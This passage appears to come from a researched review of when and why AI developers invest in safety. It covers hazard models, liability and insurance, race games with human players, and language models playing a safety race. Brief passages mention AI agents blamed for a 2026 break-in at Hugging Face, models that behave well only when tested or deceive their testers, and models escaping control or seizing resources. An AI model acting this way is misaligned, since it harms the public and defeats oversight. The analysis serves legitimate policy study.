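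These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. A year of research would multiply later hazards by about 0.25 if the pause lowered that chance to 30 percent instead, and by about 0.49 if the pause lowered it only to 50 percent.

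"Early" here also means the first months after AI has automated software engineering. Hanson was objecting to work that began decades before the danger, on systems nobody could describe, and the model does not cover that period.

### Why the models disagree about timing

In growth models, resources shift towards safety over time. In Gan's baseline, safety research should instead shrink relative to the computing power used to serve customers. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions.

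He gives customer services the same weight in the budget at every date. In the growth models, giving up a bit more for safety hurts people less as they grow richer.

He also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, for example because an AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. Under that assumption, what researchers learn in the last month can reduce only one month of danger. If the danger continues, late research is worth more, but this alone does not reverse the result. Continuing danger affects the overall risk much more. In one test with the same budget, the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent under a constant rule.

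Finally, learning in the model depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. Five percent of a large stock of chips produces no more safety knowledge than 5 percent of a small one, but it would be worth more to customers. If the part of safety research that uses chips also grew with the square root of their number, the growth in computing power would no longer favour early research.

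The model can also test the argument that better tools justify waiting. Safety research's share could start to rise relative to customers' share only if its productivity grew by over 5.5 percent a month, nearly doubling every year. The yearly doubling in the example above would barely meet this minimum, and other forces in the model would still favour early work. The result did not change when Gan let productivity triple over the 18 months.

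In the cases discussed so far, safety knowledge does not lose value. Gan also tests cases in which it becomes less useful as models grow stronger. The best plan could shift towards later safety research in only one tested case, which combines this loss with a tripling of productivity. In that case, knowledge from the start of the period loses half its value by the end. Hanson's argument is strongest under these conditions, when early results do not last and later researchers are much better equipped.

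### Catching up later

A developer that has neglected safety research might hope to make up for it with a burst of spending. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same scenario to study a rule like an if-then commitment. A regulator sets a hazard ceiling of close to 1 percent a month, and a developer that reaches it must slow down and use the computing power it saves for safety research.

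Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes about eight months when safety gets its usual 5 percent of the developer's computing power. If safety got all of it, each halving would take 2.9 months, so making the final model safe enough would take at least 17 months. Using 20 times as much computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, partly because some learning comes from experience with the models, which needs no dedicated chips, and additional chips bring diminishing returns.

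Seventeen months may be too long, because the scenario allows at most 12 months of delay before a rival could catch up. By the same arithmetic, a developer that had kept up its usual safety research for 18 months would need only about 11 more months of full effort. Catching up on safety late therefore depends on having done some of the work early. Gan adds that a pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

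He also considers the opposite order, in which a developer puts all its computing power into safety research before developing its models. Computing power quadruples in a year in the scenario, so after waiting a year the developer could repeat the original course of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the fitted productivity, the version that keeps both promises with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of their services over five years.

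All of this depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much it reduces hazard. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no policy could both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

### Less time with each generation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that faster development makes it harder to use better AI for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more capable one arrives, so they have learned less by the time developers reach any given level of capability.

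Trammell and Aschenbrenner come close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that faster technological progress shortens the time civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. A newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

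The two positions differ mainly on what makes systems safer. Faster development reduces safety if safety depends on how many months researchers have, but brings it sooner if it depends on wealth and on protective technologies that also speed up. The 2024 version also shows that acceleration can raise the risk when dangerous technology speeds up but protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. A race to build more capable AI resembles that case if developers neglect safety research.

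In Gan's model of computing power, slowing down increases safety knowledge but also lengthens exposure to each dangerous model. At the constant 14.8 percent share, the gain from more knowledge is more than five times the harm from longer exposure, so slowing down makes development safer. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the harm would exceed the gain. The two effects balance at about 16 percent of the baseline productivity.

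### Which work to do early

Supporters of early safety work can still want some of it done later. In his 2014 essay, Ord recommends starting with work that improves everything after it, such as choosing a direction, building skills and attracting more people, and leaving more of the detailed research on particular risks for later. Hanson would agree about the detailed research, but he rejected early efforts to build a field because he thought AI was too far away. Their disagreement about building a field is therefore about when AI will arrive.

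Uncertainty about the dates strengthens the case for starting early. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time* (2015), argues that only people working now can help if the danger comes soon, while many more people will have worked on it if it comes late. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives after 500 researcher-years of safety work and an 80 percent chance that it arrives after 10,000. Suppose also that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. A researcher-year now helps in both cases and is worth

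0.2/500 + 0.8/10,000 = 0.00048

A researcher-year after the early date helps only if the danger comes late, so it is worth 0.8/10,000, or 0.00008. An early researcher-year is worth six times as much, even though the danger will probably come late. A funder should still wait if better tools and more concrete problems would make later researchers more than six times as productive.

### When others would have acted anyway

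Early safety work may also achieve less than it appears to because other people do less in response. Suppose AI systems would cause 100 visible failures a year without any safety work, and each safety project prevents one. Companies fund projects until customers and regulators stop complaining, which happens at 20 failures, so they fund 80. If a charity then funds 10 similar projects, the companies need to fund only 70. The total is still 80, so the charity has saved the companies money but prevented no additional failures.

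Early work could delay government action in the same way. Incidents make officials and the public more aware of the risk. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. Safety work that prevented such incidents might also remove the pressure for stricter rules. This could be dangerous if AI systems later became able to escape human control permanently, because the first serious failure after that point might be a catastrophe instead of a warning.

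Hanson told AI Impacts that if many people warn the public about AI long before the problem is acute, the public may come to see the warnings as false alarms and take them less seriously when the danger is real.

Nobody has measured how much other actors offset early safety work. The offset is complete only if companies and governments respond reliably to visible failures, and they may respond too late or choose measures that hide the failures without removing the cause. The failures also do harm themselves. Funders can avoid much of the problem by choosing work that companies have no commercial reason to do soon and that does not affect today's failures, such as research on far more capable systems or on ways to verify an international treaty. The argument is therefore more useful for choosing which early work to fund than as a case against funding any.

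### What decides the timing

Suppose the hazard is 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent in four successive years, and a research programme halves it once complete. Completing the programme before the first year removes 7.5 percentage points of hazard in total, while completing it just before the fourth year removes 4. The later programme would be the better use of money if it cost less than about half as much.

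This comparison assumes that early results last. If the protection from the early programme fell by half every year, it would remove only half a point in each year, or 2 points in total, half as much as the later programme. The record so far is mixed. Companies still use training with human feedback, which predates modern chatbots, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up much of its early mathematical work. Even training with human feedback may not last, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only for a limited range of capabilities.

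The longer safety work takes, the earlier a developer must start it. If the programme takes two years and more money cannot shorten it, researchers have to begin at the start of the second year, when the hazard is 2 percent, to protect against the 8 percent hazard in the fourth.

When risk rises faster, the early years matter less, but a late start is more harmful. If the hazard quadrupled every year and still reached 8 percent in the fourth year, that year would account for three quarters of the total risk, so researchers would lose little by finishing just before it. But to finish by then, they would have to begin the two-year programme when the hazard was only half a percent.

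## The case that customers, liability and self-interest make firms invest early

Some argue that AI firms have good reasons to spend money on safety from the day they start selling products, because customers see the failures and the firm loses money as a result. Both sides of the dispute over timing, by contrast, treat safety research as preparation for a future danger.

In a 2017 talk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, described a household robot that has to feed hungry children but finds the fridge empty. The robot cooks the family cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell said that one such incident would end the household-robot industry. Robot makers therefore have a strong incentive to teach robots what people care about long before any machine outperforms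 people in general.

People who hold this view add that the methods for controlling a model also make it more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small language model trained on human feedback to answers from one about a hundred times larger that lacked this training. A firm that cared only about sales would therefore have paid for the training.

They also argue that the people who run AI firms would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. This gives them a reason for caution, but not enough of one. Suppose a chief executive would accept a 1 percent chance of dying for the sake of the firm's success. Releasing the system exposes eight billion other people to the same chance, which means 80 million expected deaths, and sharing the risk does not make the executive give weight to those deaths. Holding back also may not save the executive, since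 a rival could cause the disaster. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies may give too little weight even to disasters that would hurt them and their customers.

### How competition can raise safety

Tsoy models the commercial incentives in a market where one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The travel agencies with chatbots are an example. The companies act in this order:

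1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own business.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Accidents cost the firms money through fines and damage to their reputations, and the number of accidents grows with use. A firm's cost per sale is

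*a* + *b*/*N*^β

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the avoidable accident cost when *N* is 1, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the avoidable cost.

A firm with lower accident costs can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell close substitutes, at 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. By Tsoy's formulas, each dollar one firm gains by reducing its accident costs takes 40 cents from the other. The firm ignores its rival's loss, so it adds safety training until the last dollar spent earns back exactly a dollar, even though the two firms together get only 60 cents from it. If β is 1, each product gets about 29 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. With five firms, the excess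 is about 91 percent.

This is the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma between firms A and B, where both did too little because each firm's safety programme helped the other. In Tsoy's market, one firm's safety training hurts the other, so both invest more than the coordinated benchmark, which is too much from the industry's point of view. Safety investment therefore does not lag in the strict sense.

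More competitors do not necessarily make products safer, however. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the safety training behind each product by about 20 percent, because each firm sells less and therefore saves less by preventing accidents. The excess over the level that would maximise industry profit grows only because that level falls even further, by about 46 percent.

Industry profit is also a narrow standard because it leaves out customers. Tsoy calculates a second benchmark that includes what customers gain from the products. By this measure, the two firms in the example train their models slightly too little and the five firms slightly too much. The second benchmark still omits any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for.

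### What the provider leaves undone

In the main version of the model, the provider loses nothing directly when a firm's chatbot causes an accident. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. Suppose extra safety training would be worth $10 million to each of five firms, and the provider can bargain for half of any gain. The provider would earn $25 million from training worth $50 million to the firms, so it would not do the training if it cost $30 million. Together, the firms would be willing to cover the $5 million shortfall, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to spend.

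The provider's underinvestment in safety does not always make the final products less safe. Firms that add their own training bring the model up to the level of safety they want, so the shortfall may only force them to spend more. It reduces safety if the provider would otherwise have taken the model beyond that level. A provider with many customers can also have a strong motive to invest, because the same training serves them all. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

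Making the provider legally liable for accidents does not always make it invest more in safety. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to compensate, and safety stays the same. Additional liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

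The lag argument is mainly about companies in the provider's position, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but in this model it is their customers who have the incentive to overinvest. The model also leaves out the reason for delay in premise 2, since no company in it can gain by releasing a product earlier. Adding several providers changes the fees but not the level of safety, because the providers compete for customers rather than to reach the frontier first.

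Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, because a firm first chooses the balance of caution and helpfulness it wants, and more data only helps the model achieve that balance. A travel agency, for instance, wants a chatbot that declines to give legal advice but still changes bookings, and more examples teach it where to draw the line. The assumption is plausible for the harms Tsoy considers, which include toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, because more training examples can reduce them.

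Safety and usefulness overlap much less for faults that customers cannot see. A model that behaved well only when being tested might please customers as much as one that always behaved well, at least until it did serious damage. The developer would then have little commercial reason to find out which kind it had built. Better control can also lead firms to give a model more important work, where the remaining faults do more harm.

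### Why safety paid in aviation

The main historical evidence for this position comes from aviation. In 2020 the political scientist Will Hunt published a study of whether competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI carelessly. He interviewed people in the industry and examined how companies were using automation. According to Gupta's (2020) summary in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm concern for safety. Companies were using AI to forecast maintenance, plan routes and advise staff, but not to take full control of a flight. They also paid for testing without being told to.

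Hunt's finding is striking because airlines compete fiercely and have very thin profit margins. Safety is still worth paying for because regulators demand very high standards and the public follows crashes closely. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Boeing paid large fines, lost future contracts and damaged its reputation for years.

A crash also makes travellers less willing to fly with any airline. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Aviation companies discourage competition over safety and share information about their mistakes. Their incentives therefore differ from those in Tsoy's model, where a firm gains by being safer than its rivals. If airlines had only a shared reputation to protect, each would be tempted to rely on the others' precautions, as in premise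 3, so common rules probably explain much of the industry's restraint.

Those rules also slowed the adoption of AI. Hunt explained in Fortune (2020) that regulators certify aircraft by analysing every possible input and output, which is often impossible for AI models. Most manufacturers and air traffic control firms were reluctant to invest seriously in AI until they knew that future rules would allow the resulting products. He expected suitable standards to take years or even decades. A lack of rules for AI kept products off the market in aviation, but a company can usually release a chatbot without comparable approval, so a lack of rules doesn't stop it.

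Aviation is much better evidence that firms can sustain high safety standards than that they adopt them early. According to Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, accidents have killed about 185,000 people since powered flight began, but the risk of dying on an American airline was close to zero in the five years before he wrote. Hunt studied the industry after a century of crashes, none of which was large enough to stop it from learning and continuing. Even then, competition could weaken safety. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had contributed to the problems behind the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

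### Where the usual pressures weaken

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which like AI companies gain by reaching the market quickly, do not race each other into selling ever more dangerous products. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. Together, these pressures keep safety above a level that regulators and customers generally accept. All three also exist in AI, but they are weaker there.

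Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it. They cannot inspect the software in an aircraft, and advanced AI models are even harder to assess because even their developers often cannot explain the models' decisions. Customers can wait to see which products fail, but that works poorly when a failure could be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge how safe their systems are, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would have to pay for every accident.

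Liability works best when a court can connect a particular harm to a particular company. If AI systems gradually make people less willing to trust what they read online, no single company is clearly responsible. Future generations cannot sue. Some victims have no influence as customers either. When a court system buys a biased tool for deciding which defendants to release before trial, the defendants suffer most from the bias, but they did not choose the tool.

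Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Badly designed rules can also increase the danger. Some companies have still asked for regulation. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for rules requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. Without such rules or liability for misuse, safeguards might cost a company more than they bring in.

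All three pressures take time to work, which is a problem if AI capabilities advance suddenly. A company whose new system was years ahead of every rival's might be able to undermine its competitors or seize resources before customers, courts or regulators could respond. The prospect of losing customers later would do little to restrain it.

The lag argument does not depend on companies being indifferent to harm. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, often assume that profit is a company's only motive so that they can examine a bad case. They do not believe this, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. In their account, a company that was certain to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile, and competition reduces that amount. Companies can therefore have commercial reasons to invest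 in safety and still invest less because they are racing, so the existence of safety budgets does not refute the lag argument.

### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

Liability is also limited because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion faces two possible accidents this year, and courts would hold it responsible for all the damage from either. It could spend $2 billion to halve the chance of one of them.

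| | More likely accident | Rarer accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance this year** | 20% | 1% |
| **Damage** | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| **Expected damage** | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Expected damage prevented by halving the chance** | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Expected saving to the firm** | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The precaution is worth $5 billion to society in both cases. The firm would pay for it to prevent the first accident but not the second, because a trillion-dollar accident would cost it only the $100 billion it has. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $900 billion. If the firm expected a government rescue, it would have even less reason to pay.

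Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. A firm's level of care can also depend on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If accidents are the main threat, the wish to survive may make it more careful than the calculation above implies. If the main threat is poor sales, as it is for a start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds, the firm may be even less careful than the calculation implies.

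Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive. If an insurer covered the whole trillion dollars, it would have to charge at least $10 billion a year for the rarer accident, or $5 billion once the firm had halved the risk. The firm would then save $5 billion on its premium by spending $2 billion on the precaution. But the law would have to require this insurance, because the firm's own expected loss from the accident is only $1 billion a year and it would not buy the insurance voluntarily.

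Insurance also weakens a firm's incentive to take care, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and adjust the premium, or if it prevents accidents in other ways. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business and encouraging box-ticking by customers. More encouragingly, American car insurers fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash and helps develop safer designs.

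Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. This is compatible with the example, because Trout counts any accident costing over $100 million as potentially catastrophic, and a company worth hundreds of billions could pay for many accidents of that size. The limit on what a company can pay matters when the damage approaches or exceeds the company's entire value.

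Trout considers other problems more important, and these are close to premises 2 and 3. Developers compete intensely for market share. Safety research has high initial costs and benefits rivals who did not pay for it. An accident comparable in effect to the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania could damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, not just the company responsible. Young firms with optimistic founders may also underestimate rare dangers.

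To address these problems, Trout recommends a law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover them all. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurers. Because this insurer would pay for accidents at any of the companies, it would have a reason to fund research that helped them all. Trout does not expect such an arrangement to develop without legislation. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the study.

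The proposal would not cover every large danger. Firms cannot insure themselves against harm they cause deliberately, and no single insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim. If a disaster destroyed the insurer and the courts, nobody could make or pay a claim.

### Which harms firms pay to prevent

How well commercial incentives work depends on who suffers the harm and how often it happens. Trout classifies accidents by these two factors and gives examples from AI.

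| | Harm to customers | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| **Large and rare** | A coding agent introduces a fault that shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Customers put the most pressure on firms over small, frequent failures that they experience themselves. A user who gets bad advice knows which product gave it and can switch to another. When a model copies someone's work, its users may not care, so most of the firm's incentive to prevent copying has to come from liability. The work's owner can sue the company, which is easy to identify.

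Large accidents are harder for the market to prevent, even when the victims are customers. A business that depends on a coding agent can demand tests and compensation in its contract, but it has little experience to help it judge how likely a rare failure is. If a model escapes during testing, the victims have no contract with the developer and may not have known that the model existed. Developers have the least incentive to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone, especially if several companies' systems contributed to it.

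The lag argument is probably wrong about everyday failures. Safety work prevents costly harm as soon as a product is on sale, so premise 1 does not hold, and the firm keeps enough of the benefit to justify paying for the work. Competition may even push the firm's spending above the level the industry would choose. For rare disasters that would harm everyone, premise 3 still largely holds, and customers give firms little reason to start early.

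Early work on everyday failures could still reduce later dangers if the same methods worked on both. Training a household robot to understand what its owners value might help with much more powerful machines. It would help less if those machines failed in ways that household robots never had, such as by deceiving their testers. The maker of a household robot can foresee a kitchen accident and knows customers would punish the company for it, but a developer may not foresee an unfamiliar danger until a system has caused harm. If the solution takes years to find (premise 5), ordinary commercial pressure will come too late.

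A company's total safety budget therefore cannot show whether firms invest early in the safety work that matters to this dispute. Suppose a firm raises its safety spending from $10 million to $100 million while its models are still fairly harmless, but spends $95 million of that on fixing offensive answers, bad advice and other faults that its customers report. The total would support the view that firms invest early, but the $5 million left for all other safety work could still be far too little and come too late.

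## Whether rivalry is the cause

A company may spend too little on safety because it has rivals, or because it doubts the danger, cares little about losses that are years away, or likes taking risks. From outside, these causes can look the same. In the earlier example of a safety programme that costs 1 percent of what a firm has at stake, a firm with no rivals starts paying for the programme once the yearly hazard passes 2 percent, while each of three rivals waits until the hazard passes 6 percent. A firm with no rivals would also wait until the true hazard passed 6 percent if it underestimated the hazard by a factor of three, or if it judged the hazard correctly but discounted at 10 percent a year and expected the losses about eleven and a half years after the spending.

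The remedies differ, however. Firms that hurry only because of each other would benefit from a rule that binds them all, so they would have reason to support it. A firm that doubts the danger would see the same rule as a burden with no benefit, and better evidence would do more to change its behaviour. Researchers can rarely separate these causes using company records, so they have turned to games and calibrated models, in which they can set the danger, the rewards and the number of rivals.

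### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which two teams develop AI over many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which costs it money, or skips them and advances faster. The faster team earns more in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that skips safety procedures may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped them. Inspectors may also catch the team, and it then earns nothing for that round.

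The virtual players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some always follow the safety procedures, some never do, and others follow them at first and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a safe team needs 30 rounds to win while an unsafe team, 1.5 times as fast, needs 20. Two safe teams share the prize and earn about 1.67 each per round. Two unsafe teams earn 2.5 each per round if they avoid setbacks, but once the chance of a setback exceeds one third, they can expect to earn less than two safe teams would. However, an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 5 per round if it avoids setbacks, and the safe team gets nothing. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe teams, the unsafe ones therefore earn more on average until the chance of a setback reaches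 about 78 percent.

Rivalry causes teams to skip precautions only when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, a team with no rival would skip them too, because finishing sooner is worth the risk. Above 78 percent, teams take precautions even when they have rivals. According to Han and colleagues, the same boundaries apply when a setback also harms the other team.

Long races turn out differently. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and each round offers a benefit of 4. The prize is worth 100 a round over 100 rounds, but only 0.01 a round over a million. In the longer race, winning matters much less than keeping a steady income, and safe teams outcompete unsafe ones at levels of risk where they would lose a short race. Teams can even be more careful than would maximize their average earnings, but that measure doesn't show what would be best for the public.

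Han and colleagues compare separate races of different lengths, not the stages of one race. But if the same logic applied within a single race, developers would grow careless as they neared the prize, which is the opposite of what the lag argument implies.

### People playing for small sums

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how they and their rivals played.

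Each participant played a company. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 token for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had advanced furthest won another 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

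A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and each pair knew which applied to them.

Suppose that players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, and let *p* be the maximum risk. Their expected earnings in tokens are:

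- both safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each
- both unsafe: (1 − *p*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*) each
- one of each, for the unsafe player: (1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*)
- one of each, for the safe player: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires the maximum risk, *p*, to be at least 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most 0.921. Only unsafe play is therefore an equilibrium below 0.515, and only safe play is above 0.921. Between these values, both are equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what the rival does.

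The table sets these payoffs beside what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Earnings if both are safe | Earnings if both are unsafe | Stable outcomes | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | Unsafe only | 64.0% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | Both | 55.8% |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | Both | 56.4% |

At 10 percent, even two players who trusted each other completely would have earned slightly more by playing unsafe, so unsafe play was not a coordination failure. At 60 and 90 percent, unsafe play greatly reduced both players' earnings, yet players still chose it more than half the time.

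Real players can also respond to each other, which makes unconditional safety a poor strategy. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in the first round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback but raises expected earnings from 59 tokens to about 99. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 percent, only unsafe play remains an equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival.

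### What moved the players

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Theory in which players copy strategies implies that unsafe play should collapse between those levels, so the game's incentives predict people's behaviour badly. A player choosing at random would have been unsafe 50 percent of the time, not far from the 56 percent observed.

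People acted somewhat less safely at the 10 percent risk level, but that comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between the risk levels were not statistically significant after accounting for nationality and other characteristics.

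Risk tolerance did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. The evidence is weaker in the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own average level of unsafe play. There, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance. Still, the researchers paired strangers at random, so partners had little reason to behave alike unless at least one of them was reacting to the other.

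The effect in the paper's title has less support. Position in the race was significant in only one of four analyses. In that analysis, players who had fallen behind chose unsafe play more often only when both players had just played safe. Players whose own last choice had been unsafe chose it slightly more often when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only after their original predictions had failed, and that these associations do not establish cause.

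### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the game against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice 22 and 33 percent of the time. People were in the middle, at 56 percent.

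People differed from each other far more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and all 11 occurred among the human players. The Claude Opus 5 sequences all fell into two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety.

Some models also responded more to the level of risk than people did. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe every time at 10 percent maximum risk but only 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. In races among three, four and five copies of GPT-5-nano, the unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 percent, so it did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. But changing the number of players also changed the payoffs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rivalry.

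Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured taste for risk had barely predicted how they played. The two results are compatible because the description in the prompt works as an instruction to the model, whereas the gamble only measured a preference that people already had.

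It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. In a separate check, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run that check on the seven models, and they call their findings exploratory. Still, the seven models behaved very differently under identical incentives, which is a problem for any account in which rewards alone determine what developers do. The leaders of AI companies may also differ in how they respond to the same incentives.

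### From a £2 prize to a company

Participants in the human experiment played for small sums. A pair who always played safe could expect about £1.18 each from the race, while a pair who always played unsafe could expect about 14 pence each when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Mistakes cost so little that some participants may not have thought hard about the rules.

Larger prizes might make people more careful or less, depending on the risk. In theory, players who worked out the incentives would play unsafe almost all the time at a 60 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Companies also make decisions over months, through boards and committees, and have reputations to protect.

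The game also leaves out harm to others. A setback hurts only the player who took the risks, and only if that player wins or ties. The game therefore doesn't test premise 3 of the lag argument, that much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals and the public. A developer has an additional reason to take risks when other people would bear some of the harm, so the experiment may understate the problem.

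A small game can show how people respond when they know the exact risks and can see their rival's last move. But we can't infer much from the size of that response about how strongly a company with billions of dollars at stake would respond.

### Three labs and a common rule

Calibrated models, by contrast, have stakes and dangers meant to resemble those of real AI companies, but equations determine what their players do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs racing through the 18-month scenario described earlier, which starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts.

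Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps its existing business, and one also wins a prize worth three times that business. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance.

When the three labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months. If one rule sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, that share falls to 0.06 percent and the period lasts 69 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent.

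To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is what the labs lose by waiting a month at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points.

Two effects account for the gap. First, a racing lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry, so it demands three times as large a reduction. This raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points. Second, a month's lead improves the lab's chance of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent of its payoff. This effect also triples because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, so it adds 7.5 points.

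The table shows what happens when Gan removes one effect or both.

| | Required hazard reduction per month of delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
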